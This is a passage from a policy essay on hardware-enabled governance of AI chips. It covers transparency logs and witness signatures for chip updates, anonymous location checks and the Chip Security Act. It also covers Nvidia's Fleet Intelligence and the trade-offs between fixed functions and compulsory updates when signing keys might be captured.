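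According to the Certificate Transparency project, an authority sends each new certificate to several independent logs. Each log immediately returns a receipt, which is a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require at least two receipts. The log computes a fingerprint of each certificate and keeps combining fingerprints in pairs until one remains. Changing or deleting an old certificate would change the final fingerprint, so outsiders can check that the log has only grown. Other organizations monitor the logs and warn website owners about unexpected certificates. According to DigiCert, a certificate authority, Chrome's new policy allows no exceptions for publicly trusted certificates after 1 June 2026.

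If chips required receipts for every policy update and extension, Northfield could find the extension Alder received in the log. The government might try to obtain false receipts by seizing the logs' keys. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that an attacker with the keys of one certificate authority and two logs could deceive a chosen victim.

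One proposal is for devices to also require signatures from a large group of independent witnesses before accepting an update. A prototype collected signatures from more than 8,000 witnesses in under two seconds and combined them into a single signature of around 100 bytes. A device can check this signature without going online, so the method would suit data centres that let data in but not out. The witnesses confirm only that they have seen the update, not that they approve of it, and they can refuse to sign a second file with the same version number. If universities, newspapers and rival companies acted as witnesses, a government would find it very hard to give a favoured company secret rules.

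The log should include readable source code as well as the compiled file. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) tested a similar log on two years of Linux updates and found many anomalies, including missing source code. An update without its source might satisfy a publication rule while leaving most chip owners unable to understand it.

People also have to read the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare did not respond until September 2025, over 18 months after the first one. Its monitoring system failed to raise alerts for this kind of certificate. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Chip owners would probably be better at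 checking a log of chip updates, because they would have only a few updates a year to read and a lot of money at stake.

Safety tests that must stay secret are harder to handle. The signers could log a test's fingerprint without revealing the questions, and a judge could later confirm that the approved laboratory had used that test. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a compromise for software. Apple devices send data for AI requests only to Apple servers whose software appears in a public log, but Apple may take up to 90 days to publish the software itself. A 90-day delay would use up three of the four months Northfield had to save its business.

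Even complete publication would not have stopped version 41, which Northfield's engineers read before they installed it. A 30-day wait would have given the company time to act on what they had read. A captor would probably exploit any emergency exception, so emergency rules should expire quickly.

### Anonymous location checks

Even when every chip has the same rules, some of those rules may depend on a server that can treat chips differently. In a location check, for example, the server's operator could lock a company's chips by not answering them in time. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips leave their identity out of their requests to the server, so the operator cannot tell which ones to ignore.

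They also mention that the operator could respond by ignoring all anonymous requests, which would force owners to identify their chips or lose the use of them. Designers could prevent this by making the chips unable to identify themselves in a location request. The operator would then have to answer every request or none, and answering none would also stop the chips of the companies it favoured.

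An honest operator might still want proof that a request came from a genuine governed chip. A blind signature can provide this without revealing which chip sent the request. In a toy example, the authority publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. A chip wants a signature on the number 31. It picks a random number, 2, calculates 31 × 2³ = 248, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 17. The authority calculates 17⁷, divides by 33, and returns the remainder, 8. The chip divides this by its random number and gets the signature, 4. Anyone can check the signature, because 4³ = 64 leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. The authority has seen only 17 and 8, so when 31 and 4 appear later, it cannot connect them to that chip. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

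Private Cloud Compute uses blind signatures to confirm that a request is valid without identifying the user. Apple also passes requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's network address. A relay would work badly for location checks because it adds delay. Without one, the operator could often recognize a data centre by its network address. Anonymity would also do little to protect a company that was the only user near a particular server.

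Dalrymple suggests having satellites broadcast signed signals that chips receive without sending anything back, so the broadcaster would have no requests to ignore. It could still switch off the signal, and whoever wrote the ruleset could still remove a company's site from the approved area.

### Computing that no update can take away

A baseline ruleset would guarantee chip owners some computing no matter what the signers did. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. The ruleset could allow any work on a small enough cluster, and could permanently allow particular workloads that the authorities had once signed as safe.

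For the first guarantee, the chip would check how many chips it was linked to and how fast the cluster could send data to the outside. Such a rule could protect large services as well as hobbyists, because copies of a finished model can serve different customers from separate clusters without exchanging data. If a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, like Nvidia's H100, 13 chips can hold one copy. A baseline that allowed clusters of 16 chips could let Northfield keep serving customers from thousands of separate clusters, although the company could not train a leading model on them.

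Governments might consider 16 data-centre chips too many. Aarne and Petrie would set the baseline near the amount of computing that criminals could get anyway, such as a small cluster of consumer chips. Owners might find ways to train one model across many small clusters, and Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to governing AI through hardware. Aarne and Petrie see no simple way to choose the baseline. A generous one would weaken the safety rules, while a very small one would be almost worthless to owners. If engineers later found a security flaw in the baseline, they could not fix it without the owners' cooperation.

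Permanent approval of a workload would have helped Northfield even more. If the baseline had covered its existing model, version 41 could not have slowed that model. But a retrained model has a different fingerprint and would need a new approval, which a captor could refuse, leaving Northfield selling an ageing product. Permanent approval is also risky for the public because, as Petrie and colleagues warn, people may not discover everything a model can do until long after its release.

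Petrie and colleagues describe an appealing way to use these approvals. If the authorities signed the most popular models and other common workloads, most chips that run finished models could operate without a licence, and companies would need licences mainly for development. A captor could then slow the next generation of AI but would have much less power over the services that people already relied on. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends a weaker protection, in which a chip that misses a required check-in loses some capabilities instead of shutting down immediately.

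### Rules about future rules

Dalrymple wanted the signers to be able to permanently restrict their own future choices. They could promise never to limit a certain kind of computing, and the chip would reject any later update that broke the promise. The original flexHEG plan would have used this to rule out updates that made chips report to the authorities.

Engineers could enforce some promises fairly easily by having a fixed part of the chip's code reject rules that read serial numbers, lacked proof of publication or set a training cap below a certain figure. But numerical promises would go out of date. A permanent ban on caps below 10²⁷ operations would protect B now, but if B's training runs grew fivefold a year, they would pass that figure in under two months. A floor of 10²⁸ would protect B for about a year and a half, but it would also prevent honest signers from stopping a dangerous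 model that needed less computing than that.

Promises about a rule's purpose are much harder to enforce. Petrie and colleagues say that engineers would need a formal language for writing rules and exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch". The language would have to be flexible enough to express rules nobody had thought of yet, but simple enough for people to reason about. The code that enforced the definitions would have to be right the first time, because nobody could update it.

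Dalrymple is more optimistic about writing that code. He cites HACMS, a US military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as proof that engineers can build software with no exploitable bugs. He also expects AI to make the necessary mathematical proofs much easier to produce. I think he is probably right, but a proof can only show that code matches its specification. Somebody still has to write the specification, and nobody has a precise one for favouritism.

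Whoever captures the system could also abuse the power to make permanent promises. Before losing an election, a government could forbid all future rules on the type of model that its favourite company makes. Its successor could not undo this without replacing the chips. Permanent restrictions should therefore need more signatures than ordinary rules, and most promises should expire after a few years. A ratchet that lets rules become looser but never stricter would avoid the need to define fairness, but it would also prevent regulators from tightening the rules in response to new dangers.

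Petrie and colleagues doubt that people with the power to set rules would choose to limit themselves. A legislature could instead require the limits before the first chips leave the factory, when nobody yet holds the keys or knows which companies a future government would want to punish.

### Dividing the work between chips and courts

| Limit | What the hardware can enforce | What a court or regulator must decide |
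|---|---|---|
| One ruleset for all chips | No rule reads a serial number or owner's name | Whether a general rule unfairly targets a company |
| Publication | Log receipts, witness signatures and a waiting period | Whether a secret test is fair and an emergency is real |
| Anonymous location checks | Requests contain no chip identifier | Whether the approved area unfairly excludes a site |
| Baseline ruleset | Small clusters and permanently approved workloads keep running | Which new models deserve approval |
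| Rules about future rules | Fixed numbers, dates and forbidden commands | Whether a new rule has a legitimate purpose |

The hardware could also make a court's decision more effective. During the 30-day wait, chips could let a court cancel the pending update and extend the existing rules by signing an order with its key. The judge would hear from B and the signers, and the chip would only have to check the court's signature. Because the new rules would not yet have loaded, B would not need a reluctant agency to sign a replacement. A captured court could use this key to block a necessary safety rule, but not to impose a new restriction.

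## Chip location checks and the case for fixed functions

Engineers could limit the power available for capture by building a chip's governance mechanism to perform one function and ensuring that no later signed update could add another. Location checking is the example closest to becoming law. In early December 2026, the US Congress was about to require it, or a substitute, on advanced AI chips sold abroad because smugglers have been taking Nvidia chips to China.

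### How a reply time limits distance

A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the result back, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. If the exchange takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is therefore no farther from the server than

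**300 × t ÷ 2 kilometres**

Suppose a company in Singapore buys some chips, and a server there gets a correctly signed reply from one of them in 10 milliseconds. That chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to reply.

The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by adding delay, but cannot make it seem nearer than it is. A busy network can also slow a reply, so the server would repeat the test and keep the fastest result. The method is too coarse to distinguish Singapore from Malaysia, which are joined by a one-kilometre causeway.

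A smuggler would do better to try to extract the chip's key. With it, a cheap device in Singapore could answer the server while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

In this arrangement the server's operator learns roughly where the chip is, and the chip only answers. Under the location rule imagined earlier for China, the chip instead times the server's reply and locks itself if the reply comes too late. Both arrangements use the same physics, but only the second lets anyone stop the chip. Petrie and colleagues include both in flexHEG.

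### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists seven co-sponsors, four of them Democrats. The sponsors argued that if officials could detect smuggling, they could relax some export controls and let trusted countries buy more chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

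In June, Huizenga offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible methods, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips for data centres. The mechanism could be a reply to a "trusted landmark server", a regular inspection, or a statement from a reliable American company that all its chips are accounted for. Officials could also accept other methods that showed with enough confidence that nobody had diverted a chip.

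The terms had become looser since 2025. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, notes that the original bill would have required the first mechanisms after 180 days, while better ones might take about four years under the committee's version. Rehman also objects that inspections need only be "periodic", which would let smugglers move chips before inspectors arrived. Huizenga's June amendment loosened the terms further by letting the department decide whether companies must report chips that fail a check, which the committee's version had required.

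The most important provisions for domestic power are the ones that keep the law narrow. The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch or a geofence (a control that stops a chip from working outside an approved area), to demand physical changes to chips for location checks, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. These provisions are weaker than bans because the law itself would not order such measures, but the department's other export powers would remain untouched.

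The amendment would also give officials some discretion. They could set requirements that differed "by geographical region and by party", so one company's customers might face heavier checks than another's. They could record the location and user of every exported chip. They could also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they found that the burden hurt American competitiveness and national security. They would have to publish proposed regulations, but the amendment adopts the export-control law's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. A captured Commerce Department could therefore use the law to harass an exporter, but not to slow a data centre in the United States.

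The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill on 5 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In July, legislators were trying to add three export-control measures to the package, Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The campaign gained support in November, when reports about Jensen Huang's private life raised fears of Chinese spying. House Speaker Mike Johnson described a growing consensus for limits on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

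Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. The other two bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of chip-making equipment. As of 4 December, negotiators were expected to release the final defence bill within days, and Congress still had to vote on it. Its terms for location checks could differ from those in the June amendment.

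### Nvidia's position on tracking and kill switches

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* interview with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives privately responded to technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

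Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But Nvidia was already promoting software to customers to estimate where their chips were, so his account is plausible. The association could still be partly right, because a check that works with cooperative customers may fail against smugglers who tamper with the chip.

Nvidia has been much firmer about kill switches. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed tracking, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, replied in a blog post the next month that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should never have them. He argued that hackers and hostile governments would look for any built-in control, and that a hard-wired one would be a permanent flaw. He distinguished this from optional software that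 the owner controls, such as a service for finding a lost phone.

Nvidia announced software of that optional kind in December 2025, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that it had no kill switch. Beijing nevertheless cautioned Nvidia about adding security vulnerabilities to its products, according to the investment site Parameter. In May 2026, Nvidia made the software generally available as Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring the health and integrity of large groups of chips, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

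On 30 November 2026, shortly before Huang was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia made the service compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips. Nvidia will also send inspectors to their sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia also created three senior compliance and security jobs that report to Huang, according to *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026).

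Nvidia and the data centre's operator share control of Fleet Intelligence. The operator installs a program that sends measurements from the chips to a service run by Nvidia. Nvidia writes the program and decides which customers must take part. When it announced the software in 2025, Nvidia described the program as read-only, meaning that it could not change a chip's settings or interrupt its work. By that description, Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip. Nvidia can still refuse to sell more chips to a company that removes the program, and a later version could do more than the first.

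Someone who captured Fleet Intelligence would therefore learn where foreign customers' chips are but could not turn them off. However, Nvidia took less than a year to turn an optional service into a condition of sale. Foster also plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and these licences would have to be verified before a chip could connect. If the bill covered American data centres, whoever issued the licences could stop chips there from operating.

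### What a fixed function protects, and what it costs

The location check in the June amendment is narrow but not fixed. It would run in software or firmware, so whoever signs that code could add a lock later. In a fixed function, the manufacturer puts the code in read-only memory or builds it into the circuits, and the chip has no way to load a replacement.

FlexHEG's designers already use a fixed function where remote control would be most dangerous. The sensors that detect tampering, and the mechanism that then wipes the keys, would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely. The updates, by contrast, would be very flexible. Petrie and colleagues would even let authorities change how often chips have to install one, so a government with the keys could shorten the deadline from three months to one week.

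A government that took office in 2032 could not change fixed functions in chips sold in 2028, and neither could someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key. The government could order manufacturers to build different chips, but a public order would give opponents time to respond.

In their essay for IFP, an American think tank, Ammann and Dalrymple treat secure updates as essential to the hardware. They want engineers to be able to patch flaws, respond to new threats and follow changes in policy. Someone trying to capture the system would need only the power to change policy, but engineers cannot easily separate that from the power to patch flaws, because both kinds of change arrive as new signed code.

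If a fixed function has a flaw, the manufacturer cannot patch it. Apple faced this problem in 2019, when a researcher published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in the read-only start-up code of every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Apple could not repair the phones it had already sold. The exploit required physical access to the phone, which limited the danger to most users, but the owner of an AI chip always has physical access to it. If someone published a similar flaw in a fixed location check, smugglers could use it for as long as the chips lasted. Rapid growth would limit the damage if new chips shipped with a correction. At the growth rate assumed earlier, the flawed chips would make up a quarter of all computing capacity after 18 months.

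### The fixed set

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described a fixed limit on cluster size in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). In their "fixed set" design, a chip exchanges data at full speed only with a small group of other chips, chosen before sale. Its connection to everything else is too slow for training a large model. No regulator has to send the chip anything after it leaves the factory.

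A set of 64 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could do about 2 × 10²³ operations in 90 days. The set would need more than 12 years to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

The limit would weaken with age, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, the amount would halve six times, and the same 64 chips could achieve in 90 days what once took 64 times as much computing, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A limit that seemed safe when the chips were new would then allow models its designers had meant to prevent, and nobody could tighten it.

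Repairs could also restore a point of control. When one of the 64 chips failed, the owner would want to add a replacement to the set. If this needed the manufacturer's signature, the manufacturer could refuse, much as code on the Newag trains allegedly reacted to a part with a new serial number. Including a few spare chips in each set sold would avoid most of these requests.

An updatable version would be easier to correct. *U.S. Export Plan Ties 200,000+ AI Chip Shipments to Data Center Investments* describes a draft American rule under which exporters might have to use software that stops buyers from forming large clusters. But whoever controlled the software could lower or raise the permitted cluster size. Neither version would suit a leading domestic developer, whose training runs need thousands of connected chips.

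### Ratchets that only loosen

To enforce a ratchet on training caps, the chip would store its current cap and reject any update that would lower it. It could record each increase by blowing a microscopic fuse, which nobody can restore.

Northfield's chips would have rejected version 41 because it imposed a safety test where none had applied. A ratchet would protect the company less if it began with a low cap. If the cap started at 10²⁷ operations and Northfield's training runs grew fivefold a year from 4 × 10²⁶, the company would reach the cap in about seven months. It would then need the signers' consent for larger runs, and a captor could hurt it by withholding that consent.

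The chip could instead raise the cap automatically, for example fivefold every year. This would take the decision away from the signers but would also commit the country to looser limits even if AI turned out to be more dangerous than expected. With a ratchet, a single careless or bribed decision to remove a limit would also last for the life of the chip, so loosening should require several independent signatures.

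### Updates that owners may decline

Signers could be allowed to write any update, as long as every chip kept working if its owner refused the update. Northfield could then have stayed on version 40. Petrie and colleagues allow for something similar, a configuration in which only the chip's owner sets its rules.

If updates were optional, owners would usually install patches that protected their models from theft, but they would have much less reason to install patches that closed loopholes they were using. Many of the flaws that help owners evade rules would therefore remain. A developer determined to train a dangerous model would refuse any new limit on it.

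The right to refuse also needs protection from commercial pressure. A vendor could put an urgent security patch and an unwelcome rule in the same file, or stop selling chips to owners who declined the rule, as Nvidia can with overseas cloud providers that reject Fleet Intelligence. The law could require separate files for patches and rules, and forbid vendors from punishing owners who refuse.

### Verification without enforcement

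A chip that only provides information about itself could support many different rules without stopping any computation. Ammann and Dalrymple compare this kind of hardware to the odometer, which cannot stop a car but gave used-car buyers a reason to trust sellers' claims.

Location checks fit this model well. If a chip in Singapore failed to respond, the manufacturer could ask the owner for an explanation, send an inspector or hold back the next delivery. The chip would keep running in the meantime, so the owner would have time to show that, for example, a cable had broken. A government could still misuse the results, for instance by investigating only companies it disliked. And if the verification software accepted updates, anyone with its signing key could make an honest company's chips send false responses. Putting a simple location check in fixed code would prevent this. Checking more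 complicated claims, such as whether a model had passed a new safety test, would still require software that could be updated.

| Design | What a captor could do | What engineers could repair | What new dangers it could meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory updates | Slow or stop chips with almost any rule | Almost any software flaw | Any that a new rule can address |
| Fixed set | Almost nothing, unless repairs need approval | Nothing on chips already sold | None |
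| Loosening ratchet | Refuse to relax a cap, or remove it permanently | Caps that are too strict | None that call for stricter rules |
| Optional updates | Trick or pressure owners into accepting | Flaws that owners want fixed | Those that owners agree to address |
| Updatable verification | Misuse or falsify reports | The verification software | Those that fines and inspections can deter |

### When the risk of capture is too high

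Suppose *c* is the chance that somebody captures the policy keys during the chips' lifetime, and *H* is the harm they would do. Suppose also that *d* is the chance of a danger that only a quick rule change could stop, and *B* is the harm that the change would prevent. Chips without compulsory updates are the better choice if

**c × H > d × B**

If, for illustration, the chance of capture were 10% and the chance of such an emergency 1%, updates would be worth having only if they prevented more than ten times as much harm as a captor would cause. Stopping an AI system that could kill millions of people might meet that test, but preventing an ordinary accident would not. Nobody can measure these quantities well.

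The case for compulsory updates depends on there being a danger that only a quick rule change could stop, which makes it weaker domestically than internationally. States cannot send police into each other's data centres, so a chip that enforces a treaty by itself has great value. At home, a government can already inspect data centres, fine their owners and cut off their electricity. It would not need to visit many buildings, since a few companies control most of the computing. With several months' warning, it could also pass a law.

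Domestic capture is also more likely when one leader can replace all the signers. In such a country, *c* is high and *d* is fairly low, so the government should not make updates compulsory. It could use fixed checks for simple facts such as location, and updatable verification for rules that are likely to change. Compulsory updates are easier to justify if the signers answer to different people and a danger might spread through data centres faster than officials could reach them.

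Uncertainty about the numbers favours starting with the narrower hardware. If a country later needed compulsory updates, it could require them on new chips, though it would have to wait for manufacturers to redesign the chips and sell them. If it began with compulsory updates, the people holding the keys might refuse to give them up.

### Control through the location servers

Someone can still abuse fixed code by controlling the signals it relies on. If Northfield's chips locked themselves whenever a location server failed to reply, a government could disable the chips by seizing the server near Northfield's data centre, without signing any update.

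The operator could also help a favoured company. The chip can confirm only that the server's reply came quickly and carried the right signature, not where the server is. If the operator copied the server's key from Singapore to Shenzhen, smuggled chips in Shenzhen would pass the check.

Several independent servers would make both abuses harder, but how much harder depends on how many replies a chip needs. If a chip needed a reply from only one of five servers, a captor would have to silence all five to stop it, but a single dishonest operator could approve a smuggled chip. If it needed two replies, a captor would have to silence four servers, and a smuggler would need two dishonest operators. Anonymous requests would also make it harder for an operator to ignore one company's chips. A successful check could stay valid for two months, giving an owner who lost contact with the servers time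 to go to court.

Other fixed functions also depend on inputs. For example, a chip with a permanent expiry date for its rules needs the current date. If it got the time from a government server, officials could keep old rules in force by sending the same date for years, or end them early by sending a future date. A clock inside the secure enclosure would prevent this, but its battery would have to last as long as the chip.
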